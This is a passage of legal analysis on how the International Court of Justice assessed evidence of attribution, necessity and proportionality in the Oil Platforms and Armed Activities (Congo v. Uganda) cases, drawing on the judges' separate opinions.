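Schwebel also disagreed about the law. He thought that Nicaragua's involvement with the Salvadoran rebels was substantial enough to count as an armed attack. His account of the facts could change the outcome only if the Court also accepted this wider definition. The majority also found that, however many weapons had crossed the border, El Salvador had not behaved like the victim of an armed attack when the American campaign began.

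Later events gave some support to Schwebel's suspicions. In November 1989, while the Sandinistas were still in power, a light aircraft carrying surface-to-air missiles from Nicaragua crashed in El Salvador. In May 1993 an explosion in Managua exposed a large store of weapons belonging to a Salvadoran rebel group. These discoveries make the Nicaraguan government's blanket denials harder to believe, but neither establishes what the government was doing between 1981 and 1985, the years for which the judges had found the evidence insufficient.

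## Proving who attacked: the missile and the mine in Oil Platforms

The United States took part in Oil Platforms to the end, so the judges had evidence from both governments and replies to most of it, which they had lacked in the Nicaragua case. They still could not establish who had attacked the two ships. Both governments chose not to call witnesses at the hearings in early 2003, so the judges had to assess written statements without questioning the people who had made them.

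### The evidence on the two ships

In late 1986 and early 1987 Kuwait feared that Iran was targeting its merchant ships, and asked the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union to register some of them under their own flags. Eleven moved to the American register. In July 1987 the United States Navy began escorting American-flagged ships through the Persian Gulf in Operation Earnest Will. The Sea Isle City had just finished an escorted voyage when the missile hit it near Kuwait's Mina al-Ahmadi oil terminal on 16 October 1987, damaging the ship and injuring six of its crew.

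According to the United States, Iranian forces fired the missile from the Fao peninsula, at the southern tip of Iraq. Iran had captured much of the peninsula in February 1986, along with three Iraqi missile sites. The United States had to show that the missile was a Silkworm launched from land, that Iran had working launchers at Fao, and that this missile had come from there. Iran disputed each point and suggested that Iraq had fired the missile to draw other countries into the war.

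On 14 April 1988, the USS Samuel B. Roberts hit a mine near Shah Allum Shoal in the central Gulf while returning to Bahrain after escorting a convoy. In the following days, Belgian, Dutch and American forces found several mines nearby with Iranian serial numbers.

The table gives the main evidence on both ships, Iran's replies, and the International Court of Justice's assessment in paragraphs 52 to 61 and 69 to 72 of its judgment.

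| What the United States offered | What Iran replied | What the judges concluded |
|---|---|---|
| **Missile:** satellite and aerial images of Fao, with an expert report, as evidence of four missile sites under Iranian control | The images are unclear, the fighting had put the captured sites out of action, and the fourth site never existed | The images are not clear enough, even with the help of both sides' experts |
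| **Missile:** no fragments of the missile itself, but an expert's statement of March 1997 on fragments from other attacks in early 1987 | Iraq could have fired the missile from land, sea or air, and had modified Silkworms with a longer range | Evidence about the other missiles is "suggestive, but no more" |
| **Missile:** statements by two Kuwaiti officers, dated May 1997, one of whom said he had watched the missile's path | The statements are largely hearsay and partly inconsistent | The judges could not rely on them |
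| **Missile:** expert opinion that a Silkworm flies straight towards its target, for up to about 105 km | It can follow a curved or bent path, and its standard range is at most 95 km | There is no need to decide, because different models existed |
| **Missile:** images showing no Iraqi launch site at Fao, and radar aircraft that had detected no Iraqi military aircraft over the northern Gulf | Iraq had a working site just west of the area that Iran held | No specific finding |
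| **Missile:** an announcement by Iran's president, three months earlier, that Iran would attack the United States if it did not "leave the region" | No specific reply in the judgment | The threat does not show that Iran carried out any particular later attack |
| **Missile:** Lloyd's Maritime Information Service, *Jane's Intelligence Review* and other public sources blamed Iran | No specific reply in the judgment | These are secondary sources, and nobody had shown what they were based on |
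| **Mine:** moored mines in the same area, with serial numbers matching other Iranian mines | The United States has no independent evidence, and Iraq may have laid the mine | "Highly suggestive, but not conclusive" |
| **Mine:** other Iranian minelaying and statements by Iranian military leaders | Iran laid mines only for defence, in the Khor Abdullah Channel | Both countries were laying mines, so other operations do not settle who laid this one |

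### Why the evidence about the missile fell short

The officer who said he had watched the missile was the only witness who linked this strike to Fao, and the judges found several faults in his statement. He gave it ten years after the event. He had not seen the launch, because the alleged firing point was too far away, and he had not seen the missile hit the ship. He had seen a missile pass overhead and, minutes later, learned that one had struck the Sea Isle City. He signed the statement in English and Arabic, but only the English text gave the missile's direction.

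That discrepancy was serious because his evidence mattered mainly for the missile's direction. Even a reliable direction might not have been enough to show who fired the missile. Iran said that an Iraqi launch site stood just west of the area Iran occupied. If the two sites were 10 km apart and the officer was 100 km away, missiles from them would have approached him from directions less than six degrees apart, and he could identify the direction only approximately.

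The two officers also reported that soldiers on Kuwaiti islands had seen six missiles leave Iranian-held territory in January, September and October 1987. This was potentially better evidence, since the soldiers had seen launches, but the Court had it only second-hand and did not discuss it separately. Both officers' statements date from May 1997, a month before the United States had to file its main written defence, and nothing in the judgment suggests that anyone had taken a formal statement from either officer in 1987.

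The judges assumed that the missile was a Silkworm while they examined the rest of the evidence. When they returned to that assumption at the end, they found "no direct evidence at all" of the type of missile that had hit the ship, and they counted this as a deficiency in the American case.

The judges did not discuss the evidence that Iraq had not launched the missile. Iran and Iraq were the only suspects that either government put forward, so anything that made an Iraqi launch less likely made an Iranian one more likely. The evidence did have weaknesses. The radar evidence covered only aircraft, and Iran had also suggested a launch from a ship or a site on land. The judges thought the American images too unclear to establish that Iran had launchers at Fao, and images of similar quality could hardly have established that Iraq had none. But the judges did not make these points themselves,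 perhaps because they had said that they did not need to choose between Iran and Iraq. Although the burden of proof was a reason not to blame Iraq, it did not justify ignoring evidence that tended to clear it.

The American judge argued in *Separate Opinion of Judge Buergenthal* that the Court had looked at each item of evidence separately, when items that prove little alone may prove more together. He thought the president's threat was highly relevant to Iran's intentions, even if it could not prove who had carried out a particular attack. He also noted that mariners in the Gulf treated the public sources as reliable, which he thought might have been enough to require Iran to show that the sources were wrong.

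His first objection is the strongest. The judges said that they had examined everything with great care, but they never explained how much the evidence amounted to as a whole. Combining the evidence could achieve only so much, because most of it depended on the assumption that the missile was a land-launched Silkworm. Suppose the judges had thought this 70% likely, and that, if it was true, the other evidence made it 95% likely that Iran had fired the missile. If the missile was of another kind, the evidence about Fao would be worth little, and Iran and Iraq might be equally likely to have fired it. The overall probability that Iran was responsible would then be 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5, or about 82%. The figures are invented, but they show how doubt about the type of missile weakens the case even when the other evidence is strong. Whether 82% would be enough depends on the standard of proof,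 which, as Buergenthal complained, the judges never stated.

He is less convincing on the public sources. A generally trustworthy shipping information service may still have taken a particular claim from an American or Kuwaiti official. The Court repeated its warning from the Nicaragua case that many reports may have a single origin, and the United States had not shown where these reports came from.

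### Why matching serial numbers were not enough

The evidence about the mine was much stronger. Within days of the explosion, a search that included forces from two other countries found mines near where the warship was hit. Some had serial numbers matching those of mines found aboard the Iran Ajr, the Iranian vessel that American forces had boarded in 1987. The United States also submitted evidence that Iran was laying mines more widely than it admitted.

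The judges nevertheless held that the United States had not proved its case. A serial number can show who made a mine, but not who laid it or whether the mine that exploded belonged to the same group as the mines found nearby. The American letter to the Security Council had claimed conclusive evidence only that Iran had made the mines, and asserted that Iran had laid them to damage American ships.

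If Iran was not responsible, either Iraq had laid a separate mine in an area that already contained Iranian ones, or someone other than Iran had laid Iranian mines. Both are possible, but the judges did not say there was evidence of either. They relied on the general fact that Iraq was laying mines too. Buergenthal asked why evidence the judges called highly suggestive was not sufficient, and they gave no answer. The finding on the mine is harder to defend than the finding on the missile.

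### The other attacks on the American list

Iran also disputed the earlier incidents that the United States cited as part of a pattern. It denied laying the mine that the Bridgeton hit about 18 nautical miles from the Iranian island of Farsi, or the one that the Texaco Caribbean hit off the coast of the United Arab Emirates. It admitted that the Iran Ajr was carrying mines when American forces boarded it about 50 nautical miles north-east of Bahrain, but said that the crew was only taking them by a safe route to a different area.

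The judges did not decide who was right. They found that even if Iran was responsible, there had been no armed attack, partly because nobody had shown that the mines were meant for American ships.

That reasoning could be a serious obstacle for a state whose ships hit mines. A country that scatters mines across a shipping lane may not care whose ships it sinks, and the victims could struggle to show that the attack was aimed at any one of them. Buergenthal objected that the treaty's security clause did not require hostile intent towards the United States in particular, and that an indiscriminate attack could therefore also justify a response under it.

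The judges probably did not mean to require intention in every case. They mentioned it while assessing a group of incidents, some of them minor. When they left open whether mining the Samuel B. Roberts could be an armed attack, they did not say that the minelayer had to intend to hit that ship or another under its flag.

### Were the platforms a military target?

Even if Iran had carried out both attacks, the United States still had to explain why it had responded by destroying oil platforms. It had more evidence about the Reshadat platforms than about the others. It said that documents from the Iran Ajr showed the platforms served as a military communications link. According to the United States, documents its forces seized on the platforms during the raid proved that Iranian personnel there had tracked the Sea Isle City on 8 August 1987, ten weeks before the missile hit it. It also cited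 witness reports, the costly detours that merchant ships made to avoid the platforms, and an expert analysis of where Iranian attacks had taken place.

Iran answered that the United States had mistranslated the documents and taken them out of context. It called the expert analysis hypothetical and said that few of the witnesses said anything specific about attacks launched from the platforms. It also argued that its boats and helicopters could operate from the mainland and islands, so it did not need the platforms as bases.

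The judges were not convinced by the American evidence, but they did not explain what was wrong with each item, although they had done so for the missile. It is therefore hard to know whether they doubted the documents or thought the documents proved too little. Tracking a tanker in August is some evidence of military use, but it falls far short of proving a role in the October attack.

There was no evidence about the Salman and Nasr complexes, which American forces attacked in April 1988, because the troops seized no papers at either. They boarded some of the Salman platforms, but not the one that housed the control centre, and explosions and fire kept them off the central platform at Nasr. The judges added that there may have been no papers to seize.

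### Necessity and the size of the response

The judges then found that the attacks were unnecessary even if the American claims about the platforms were true. One reason was that the United States had never protested to Iran about the platforms, although its April 1988 letter to the Security Council mentioned four warnings about minelaying.

This reasoning is open to question, because a government may have good reasons not to tell an opponent that it is watching a site, and a protest could prompt the opponent to reinforce the site. But if the platforms were helping to direct attacks on ships, asking Iran to stop was an obvious step before destroying them. The United States does not seem to have explained its silence to the judges.

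The other reason was the unplanned attack on the R-4 platform, the "target of opportunity". The judges took this from press reports of a Pentagon spokesman's statement. This was consistent with their treatment of the shipping publications, because the United States could have denied its own spokesman's words and did not, whereas the judges had no way to check the claim in the publications that blamed Iran.

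On proportionality, the judges considered the whole American operation of April 1988, known as Praying Mantis, including its attacks on Iranian ships and aircraft. They could not rule on the legality of those other attacks because Iran had complained only about the platforms, but they refused to judge the attack on the platforms in isolation. They found both the whole operation and the attack on the platforms alone disproportionate to the mining of one warship. A government that answers an incident with several strikes on the same day should therefore expect a court to consider all of them, even if the lawsuit is about only one.

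### What proof of Iranian responsibility would have changed

The next table gives the findings on each of the two American operations separately. It shows what would have remained of each self-defence claim if Iran had fired the missile and laid the mine.

| Requirement | October 1987: Reshadat | April 1988: Salman and Nasr |
|---|---|---|
| Iran was responsible | Not proved | Not proved |
| The incident was an armed attack on the United States | Not met, even if Iran was responsible | Left open: one mine might be enough |
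| Force against the platforms was necessary | Not met | Not met |
| The platforms were a military target | Evidence not convincing | No evidence offered |
| The response was proportionate | Might have been, if it had been necessary | Not met |

Both self-defence claims would have failed even if the United States had proved that Iran was responsible. The October raid would still have failed because the incidents were not serious enough and the attack was unnecessary. The claim for the April operation would have been stronger on whether there had been an armed attack, but it would have failed on necessity and, almost certainly, proportionality. The only doubt about proportionality arises because the judges described the mining as the work of "an unidentified agency" and did not say how large a response to a proven Iranian attack could have been. But their reasons concerned the limited damage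 to the ship and the scale of the American operation, which would have been the same whoever had laid the mine.

The judges' findings on necessity were enough on their own to defeat both claims, so much of the evidence in the case concerned a question that did not decide the outcome. Those findings rested on a few facts that the American government knew or could have discovered before it attacked.

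### Why neither side won its claim

Although the Court rejected the plea of self-defence, Iran still had to prove its own claim under Article X of the 1955 treaty, which guaranteed "freedom of commerce and navigation" between the territories of the two countries. To win, it had to show that the attacks had interfered with that freedom.

The United States argued that no breach was possible because its forces had not destroyed any oil. It said the oil leaving the platforms still contained gas, water and hydrogen sulphide, so it was not yet safe to export, and that the attacks had not damaged the undersea pipelines. The judges disagreed, finding that destroying installations that produce oil for export does, in principle, interfere with trade. They also noted that nobody had planned the attacks with the treaty in mind. They rejected the argument that the platforms were military installations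 outside the treaty's protection, because the evidence for it was no better than when they had considered self-defence.

Article X protected only trade between Iran and the United States. In October 1987 American buyers were still importing Iranian crude oil, but the Reshadat platforms and the connected Resalat complex were under repair after the Iraqi raids. Iran said the work was due to finish around 24 October, and the American embargo took effect on 29 October. Iran's claim therefore depended on about five days in which the platforms might have produced oil for the American market if the United States had not attacked. The judges doubted that the work was so close to finished, since Iran had also said that workers were dismantling the turbines for repair at the time of the American attack.

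The Nasr platforms were working normally in April 1988, and Iran argued that their oil would still have reached the United States indirectly, despite the embargo. European refineries bought Iranian crude and sold petrol and other products to American customers, which the embargo allowed. The judges accepted that considerable quantities of these products were reaching the United States. But they held that Iran's sale to the European buyer and the European seller's sale to the American customer were separate transactions, so there was no trade between Iran and the United States.

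The same limit defeated the American counter-claim, which sought reparation for ten attacks on ships between July 1987 and June 1988. None of the ships was sailing or trading between the two countries. The tanker Esso Freeport was going from Saudi Arabia to Louisiana. The Samuel B. Roberts was a warship, which the treaty did not protect. The Texaco Caribbean was carrying Iranian oil to Rotterdam. Iran conceded that this ship was engaged in trade between the two countries, because its own claim depended on counting indirect trade. The United States had opposed that view when answering Iran's claim, but its counter-claim depended on a similar one.

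The United States argued more generally that Iran had made the whole Gulf unsafe. The judges replied that trade between the two countries had continued until the embargo. Because the counter-claim failed on this ground, they never had to decide whether Iran had carried out any of the ten attacks.

In the rulings at the end of the judgment, the judges rejected both the self-defence argument and Iran's claim in a single paragraph. They dismissed the counter-claim separately, by fifteen votes to one. Bekker (2003), in *The World Court Finds that U.S. Attacks on Iranian Oil Platforms*, summed up the result as an unlawful use of force that did not violate the treaty. The ruling is more cautious, because the judges declared that the treaty's security clause did not justify the attacks but did not formally declare that the United States had breached the general ban on force.

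### Whether the judges needed to rule on self-defence

The judges considered self-defence before trade, and gave their reasons in paragraphs 37 and 38. If they had started with trade, they would have found that the United States had not breached Article X and dismissed Iran's claim without reaching the question of self-defence.

The International Court of Justice said that it was free to choose the grounds for its decisions, and that the original dispute had been about the use of force, not the treaty. The United States still maintained that it had acted in self-defence, and had told the Court that the issue was of the highest importance to all countries. The judges also had to explain how a commercial treaty gave them power to decide this issue. The treaty began with a promise of peace and friendship, and they thought the two countries could not have meant its security clause to permit one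 of them to use unlawful force against the other. Applying the clause therefore required them to apply the law of self-defence.

William Taft, the State Department's Legal Adviser, who had led the American team at the hearings, later published a reply to the judgment. Judges who had voted with the majority also criticised it. Higgins, in *Separate Opinion of Judge Higgins*, agreed that both claims should fail, but thought that the finding on the security clause did not belong among the formal rulings. In its final requests, Iran had asked the Court only to find a breach of Article X, and a defence normally appears in the reasoning of a judgment. Higgins found only one earlier case in which the judges had rejected a defence in the rulings themselves. That was Nicaragua, where the claimant had asked for a finding under general international law and the United States was absent.

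Higgins also thought that her colleagues had misused an American argument. The United States had said that the Court could take the two articles in either order, because if the judges found no breach of Article X or accepted the security clause, they would not need to consider the other article. It had not invited the Court to rule on both.

Buergenthal relied on the rule that a court must not decide more than the parties have asked it to. States consent to the Court's jurisdiction only within limits, and he thought the judges were avoiding those limits by using a defence to rule on a wider dispute. He accepted that they could examine the security clause first, but once they found no breach, the clause had nothing left to excuse. In his view, the ruling on self-defence should not count as an authoritative statement of the law.

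*Separate Opinion of Judge Owada* reached a similar conclusion from the logic of the treaty. The Court's jurisdiction covered Article X, and the security clause mattered only as a possible defence to a breach of that article. The judges were free to choose their grounds when several independent grounds could decide a case, but that was not the situation here. Owada distinguished the Nicaragua case because the Court then had jurisdiction over the whole treaty involved and over customary law. He argued that the governments' quarrel in 1987 and 1988 had no direct legal relevance to what they had asked the Court to decide.

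The critics have the better argument about the formal ruling. It made no difference to the result, since Iran would have received nothing even if the judges had started with trade. The judges' decision to examine the American defence first is easier to justify, because accepting it would have ended Iran's claim. But they could have left their conclusion on it in the reasoning, where both Higgins and Buergenthal accepted that a court has more freedom.

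A state that uses force can therefore win a lawsuit and still have a court publicly reject its account of why it acted. Other writers have treated the judgment as part of the law on force regardless of how the judges reached it. Von Carlowitz, who had been one of Iran's lawyers in the case, describes it in *Interpreting Self-Defense Restrictively* as the third in a series of decisions in which the Court has read that law restrictively.

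### What evidence might have been enough

The judges did not say what evidence would have satisfied them, but their criticisms give a fair idea. For the missile, they would have needed evidence of its type, which fragments from the ship could have provided. Because Iran claimed that Iraq had Silkworms too, the United States would also have needed to show where the missile came from. A recorded radar track of its flight, or signed statements taken in October 1987 from soldiers who had seen the launch, would have been much stronger than an officer's memory. Clearer images from the days around the attack might have shown any working launchers at Fao.

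For the mine, the United States lacked evidence connecting the serial numbers to the people who had laid the mines. A sighting of an Iranian vessel laying mines near Shah Allum Shoal in the weeks before the explosion might have provided it, as might a chart or log recording the operation. Iranian forces had left documents on the Iran Ajr in 1987, so it was possible to obtain evidence of this kind. Remains of the mine that exploded could have shown whether it was the same type as the others. Evidence that Iraq had not been laying mines in that part of the Gulf would also have helped, since the judges doubted the claim mainly because both countries were using mines.

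To meet the requirement of necessity, the United States would have needed different evidence, most of it recorded before it attacked the platforms. It could have protested to Iran about the radar and helicopters at Reshadat when it protested about mines. It could also have drawn up a list of targets in advance, explaining what each platform contributed to the attacks on shipping and why only destroying it would stop them. No such explanation existed for R-4, which US forces chose on the day.

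## Proving a government is behind armed groups: Uganda in Armed Activities

In Armed Activities, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda largely agreed that Ugandan rebels had carried out the raids Uganda complained of, whereas the two governments in Oil Platforms disagreed about who had attacked the ships. Uganda still had to prove that the Congolese government was behind the rebels.

According to Uganda, rebels in eastern Congo (then Zaire) began raiding its territory in 1994 with help from the Zairean government. In May 1997 Laurent-Désiré Kabila overthrew that government with Ugandan and Rwandan support. He allowed Uganda to fight the rebels on his side of the border, and by the spring of 1998 about 2,000 Ugandan soldiers were there. Relations then broke down, and on 2 August part of the Congolese army rebelled against Kabila.

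Uganda argued that Kabila was by then conspiring with Sudan, its long-standing enemy, and the Allied Democratic Forces (ADF), a Ugandan rebel group operating from the Congo. It said this threat led its military leaders to decide on 11 September to send more troops and seize airfields and river ports in northern and eastern Congo. By early July 1999 Ugandan forces held the airport at Gbadolite, in the north-west. The Congo maintained that Uganda and Rwanda had invaded in early August to overthrow Kabila because he was trying to reduce their influence.

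### Five raids and an alleged alliance

The judges were convinced that five attacks had taken place in Uganda in the summer of 1998:

- On 8 June, attackers killed 33 students and abducted 106 at Kichwamba Technical School.
- Another attack near Kichwamba killed five people.
- On 26 June, attackers killed or wounded 11 people in the village of Benyangule.
- On 5 July, they abducted 19 trainee priests at Kiburara.
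- On 1 August, they killed three people in the town of Kasese.

At the hearings Uganda alleged a sixth attack, with 33 deaths, but the judges could not establish what had happened. The Congo did not deny that attacks had occurred but blamed the ADF alone.

In its account of the alliance, Uganda said that Kabila had visited Sudan in May 1998 and offered it the use of Congolese airfields, and that Sudan had delivered three planeloads of weapons to Kinshasa, the Congolese capital, on 14 August. It also said that a Sudanese aircraft had bombed Ugandan positions at Bunia on 26 August, and that a Sudanese brigade of 2,500 soldiers was at Gbadolite, preparing to fight.

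Some of these claims would not have helped Uganda even if true. A government facing a rebellion or an invasion may invite another state to help it, so the judges held that Sudanese training and transport for the Congolese army gave Uganda no right to use force. Uganda needed evidence that the Congo and Sudan had supported attacks on Uganda itself.

### How the judges chose between sources

In paragraphs 57 to 61 of *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005), the judges of the International Court of Justice said they would treat with caution any material that a party had prepared for the lawsuit or that came from a single source. They preferred evidence from the time of the events, given by people with direct knowledge. As in the Nicaragua case, they paid particular attention to admissions by officials that were unfavourable to their own state. They also gave weight to evidence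 whose accuracy no impartial person had challenged before or during the lawsuit.

The Court said that testimony from people directly involved deserved "special attention" if experienced judges had cross-examined them. It had such testimony from the Porter Commission, an inquiry that the Ugandan government set up in May 2001 under a judge, David Porter. The commission was investigating allegations that Ugandans were plundering the Congo's natural resources, but it also questioned ministers and army officers under oath about the military campaign. Uganda and the Congo both accepted its report.

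Uganda asked the Court in October 2003 to let it call two witnesses. The Congo objected, and the Court refused, saying only that it would not be appropriate in the circumstances. The Court therefore relied on a Ugandan inquiry's questioning of Ugandan officials and did not question Uganda's chosen witnesses itself.

### Why Uganda's documents failed

Most of Uganda's evidence of the alliance came from its own government. An undated, unsigned military intelligence report was the only source for the alleged bombing of Bunia, the arrival of the Sudanese brigade and a joint Congolese and Sudanese deployment on the Ugandan border. It was also the main evidence for the weapons delivery. Uganda based its claim that Kabila had offered Sudan his airfields on the same report and a speech that its president, Yoweri Museveni, made to parliament in 2000.

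Uganda's outside sources did not supply the missing proof. It cited a report by the campaign group Human Rights Watch on slavery in Sudan, and another on child soldiers in northern Uganda. Some of the newspaper articles it filed blamed only the ADF for the raids, and very few mentioned Sudan.

A captured rebel admitted taking part in the attack at Kichwamba, but he spoke only of an "intention" to obtain supplies and refuge from the Congolese government. He had not signed the record of his interrogation, and nothing in his statement implicated the Congo. Late in the case, Uganda also produced what it said were revelations by two former ADF commanders, without explaining how it had obtained them.

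Uganda's ambassador to the Congo swore in 2002 that documents at his embassy in Kinshasa had shown Sudan supplying the ADF. The judges gave his affidavit "a certain respect", but considered it indirect and unverified information from a party to the case. They also found that property and archives had disappeared from the embassy, in breach of the Congo's duty to protect it. In assessing the affidavit, they did not consider whether the missing documents he described might have been among those archives.

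The best independent evidence came from the International Crisis Group, a non-governmental organisation that reports on conflicts. In August 1998 it described the ADF as financed by Iran and Sudan. This supported part of Uganda's case, but the organisation also said that the rebels were exploiting the Congolese army's inability to control the border area. The judges took this to mean that the raids were not Congolese policy. The report therefore hurt Uganda's case more than it helped, because Uganda had to prove that the Congolese government was involved.

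The Court could still give some weight to an unsigned internal document if an outside source supported it. Uganda claimed that Kabila had recruited thousands of former Rwandan soldiers and members of the Interahamwe, the militia behind much of the 1994 genocide in Rwanda. The United States had condemned such recruitment in October 1998, and the judges said this gave "some credence" to Uganda's own reports, but they dismissed the point because they thought it concerned Rwanda more than Uganda.

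Kateka objected to this in *Dissenting opinion of Judge ad hoc Kateka*. Uganda had appointed him to the bench for this case, as a party may when no judge has its nationality, and he saw the decision as part of a tendency to discount evidence in Uganda's favour. He pointed out that Uganda's military leaders had named these groups as a threat in September 1998. That is a good answer to the argument that the recruits were only Rwanda's concern, but it does not show that the Congolese government had sent them to attack Uganda. Uganda's lawyers never explained to the Court how the recruitment of these groups created a right of self-defence.

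The judges described the standard of proof they required in several ways, an inconsistency James Green has criticised. But the flaws they found in Uganda's documents would have mattered under any of these descriptions, because the judges often could not tell who had written a document or how its author knew the information in it.

### The same rules applied to the Congo

The Congo claimed that on 4 August 1998 Ugandan and Rwandan soldiers boarded airliners in the eastern city of Goma, flew to the Kitona air base and set out to capture Kinshasa. Kitona is near the Atlantic coast, about 1,800 km from Uganda. Uganda said it had declined Rwanda's invitation to help remove Kabila.

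The Congo promised testimony from captured Ugandan soldiers but never produced it. It did produce an interview with an airline pilot, which a Congolese military security service had conducted more than three years after the events and 20 months after the lawsuit began. The judges thought the setting was not conducive to impartiality. Another pilot gave a statement in October 1998, weeks after the operation, but there was no indication of how or in what circumstances he gave it.

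The Congo also relied on a prisoner it called Salim Byaruhanga. It filed a video in which a man gave that name, but provided no translation and did not say where the tape came from. The Ugandan army's chief of staff swore that no officer of that name existed. The Court treated his affidavit with the same caution it had shown towards ministers' evidence in the Nicaragua case. It did not need to decide whether he was right, because no evidence linked the prisoner to Kitona.

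The most damaging evidence against the Congo's claim came from its own government. In a letter to the Security Council on 2 September 1998, the Congo's ambassador attributed the operation to 800 Rwandan soldiers. An official report that the Congo filed with its lawsuit also blamed Rwanda. The International Court of Justice concluded that the Congo had not proved that Uganda took part.

The judges also found that neither side's sketch maps had enough authority or credibility to rely on, and that the maps were useful "at best" for understanding what each side was claiming. Judge Kooijmans had asked both governments which areas Uganda controlled and which the Congolese rebels controlled. The Congo referred to a map it had adapted from one by the International Crisis Group, whose report had counted against Uganda. The original showed approximate positions, and in the north-west it grouped Ugandan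 troops with the Movement for the Liberation of the Congo (MLC), a rebel force that Uganda supported. The judges could not treat every MLC position as Ugandan without first deciding whether Uganda controlled the MLC.

The Court established most of the Ugandan advance from evidence including a list of places and "dates of capture" that the Ugandan army had given the Porter Commission. It did not accept claims the Congo could not support, such as the claim that Uganda had taken the town of Kindu in October 1998. Uganda denied this in detail, the Congo did not reply at the hearings, and Kindu was not on the army's list.

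Uganda had failed to prove that the Congo was behind rebel forces, and the Congo also failed to prove that Uganda had created or controlled the MLC, another rebel group. The Congo cited a book by the MLC's leader, Jean-Pierre Bemba, but the cited pages did not support the claim, and Bemba had insisted in 1999 that he was in charge. Uganda was therefore not responsible for everything the MLC did, although its training and military support for the group's armed wing were unlawful in themselves.

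### What Ugandan officers had admitted

Uganda's legal argument depended on separating the period of Congolese consent from the period of self-defence, which it said began on 11 September 1998. But Ugandan forces had captured the border towns of Beni and Bunia on 7 and 13 August, and Watsa later that month. On 1 September they were at Kisangani airport, far from the border.

The judges found that the Congo's consent had ended by 8 August at the latest, when it accused Uganda of invasion at a summit in Victoria Falls. They also held that the consent had covered only action against rebels near the border, whereas Uganda was now capturing towns and airports. Only self-defence could have justified these attacks, but Uganda had not claimed it for the August operations.

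The evidence from the Porter Commission made it harder still to separate Uganda's military actions in August from those in September. General James Kazini, who commanded the Ugandan forces in the Congo, told the commission that a new operation, Safe Haven, began with the capture of Beni. Until then, he said, his troops had carried out normal operations against the rebels. He also said that "we decided to launch an offensive together with the rebels", meaning the Congolese rebels who had risen against Kabila. He said the aim was to crush "the bandits" and their allies in the Congolese army.

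Kazini had no apparent reason to invent an account that damaged his own government, and he gave it when a judge questioned him. A government preparing to plead self-defence therefore has to consider what its officials have said in other proceedings, including those held for different purposes.

### The High Command's reasons

Both governments relied on a document that the Ugandan army's High Command adopted on 11 September 1998. It contained a decision "to maintain" Ugandan forces in the Congo to secure Uganda's "legitimate security interests". The High Command listed five objectives:

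1. Deny Sudan the opportunity to use Congolese territory to destabilise Uganda.
2. Neutralise Ugandan rebel groups that had been receiving help from the Congolese and Sudanese governments.
3. Ensure that the political vacuum and fighting in the Congo did not harm Uganda's security.
4. Prevent the Interahamwe and former Rwandan soldiers from continuing to attack Ugandans from the Congo.
5. Be in a position to protect Uganda's territory against "irresponsible threats of invasion".

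The judges found that these aims were mainly preventive and did not fit the legal concept of self-defence, although Uganda told the Court that it was responding to attacks already made. They said that only the second objective referred to a response to past events. This is slightly unfair to Uganda, because the fourth objective also described armed groups as already launching attacks. The judges' broader criticism is stronger. The High Command had not accused the Congo of an armed attack, or mentioned Kichwamba or any of the other raids that Uganda later relied on in court.

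In paragraph 148 the judges stated the general rule that Article 51 permits force only within strict limits, and that a state may not go beyond them to protect "perceived security interests". The state has other options, including an appeal to the Security Council. The judges acknowledged that instability in the Congo had harmed Uganda's security, and that African leaders had recognised the security needs of the Congo's neighbours as legitimate. Even a real and widely recognised security problem therefore does not in itself give a state the right to use force.

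### Why the plea of self-defence failed

Uganda did not report to the Security Council in August or early September 1998 that it was acting in self-defence, and it never claimed that the Congolese army had attacked it. Its self-defence claim therefore depended on whether the Congo was responsible for the ADF's raids. The judges found "no satisfactory proof" that the Congolese government had been involved, directly or indirectly, and concluded that neither the government nor anyone acting on its behalf had sent the rebels. In their view, even if the raids were counted together, they were not attributable to the Congo.

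Because Uganda's plea of self-defence had failed, the judges did not need to decide whether its response had been necessary and proportionate. They commented anyway that capturing airports and towns hundreds of kilometres from the border seemed to be neither.

The Court also did not decide whether the raids were grave enough to be an armed attack. On the same day, 19 December 2005, the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, set up under the two countries' peace agreement of December 2000, ruled on the gravity of a series of border incidents. In May 1998 Eritrean troops with tanks and artillery had attacked and occupied the Ethiopian-administered town of Badme. Eritrea pleaded self-defence, arguing that Ethiopia was occupying Eritrean land and had attacked Eritrean soldiers near Badme a few days earlier. The commission received conflicting accounts of the earlier clashes, but was satisfied that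 they were minor encounters between small patrols. It held that such encounters are not armed attacks, even if people die, and that a state may not use force to settle a territorial dispute. It also noted that Eritrea had not reported to the Security Council. The ADF's raids were different because they included the killing of 33 students at a school, so the ruling does not show how the commission would have classified them.

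The International Court of Justice held by sixteen votes to one that Uganda had violated the ban on force. In 2022 it set the compensation at 325 million US dollars, to be paid in five yearly instalments. *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo*, a commentary on the 2022 judgment, reports that the judges did not excuse Uganda from paying for damage outside the Ituri district just because rebel groups and other states had contributed to it.

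### When a government fails to control rebels

Uganda's counter-claim also raised the possibility that the Congolese government had broken the law by tolerating the rebels, even if it had not supported them. On this point Uganda did not have to prove a conspiracy, because the Congo admitted that anti-Ugandan groups had been on its territory since at least 1986.

Uganda said that before May 1997 the rebels operated freely because the border area was mountainous, more than 1,500 km from Kinshasa and almost without government presence. The judges relied on this description to find that neither country had been able to stop the rebels, and that Zaire's inaction did not amount to tolerating them. They also noted that the Congo fought the rebels alongside Uganda in the year after May 1997. From August 1998, the Congo was itself entitled to use force in self-defence against Uganda.

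Kooijmans (2005), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Kooijmans*, disagreed about the earliest period, because there was no evidence that Zaire's government had tried to control the rebels. His objection is persuasive because a government that has tried to control armed groups should be able to show orders, patrols or arrests, whereas its neighbour can hardly prove that the government did nothing. The Court's approach makes it difficult to hold a weak government responsible for failing to act, even if it never tried.

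### Attacks that no government ordered

The judges said they did not need to decide whether a state may use force in self-defence against large-scale attacks by irregular forces. Uganda had argued that it may if the state where such groups are based tolerates them. The Congo replied that this would greatly lower the standard the Court had set in the Nicaragua case.

Kooijmans regretted that the Court had "missed a chance to fine-tune" that standard, which lawyers had increasingly criticised since 1986. He agreed that the Congo was not responsible for the raids, but thought the Court should not have stopped there. Article 51 refers to an armed attack without saying that a state must have carried it out. He saw nothing in the text to prevent a state from defending itself when irregular forces launch an attack that would count as an armed attack if a regular army had carried it out. He thought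 it would be unreasonable to deny this right merely because no state was behind the attack.

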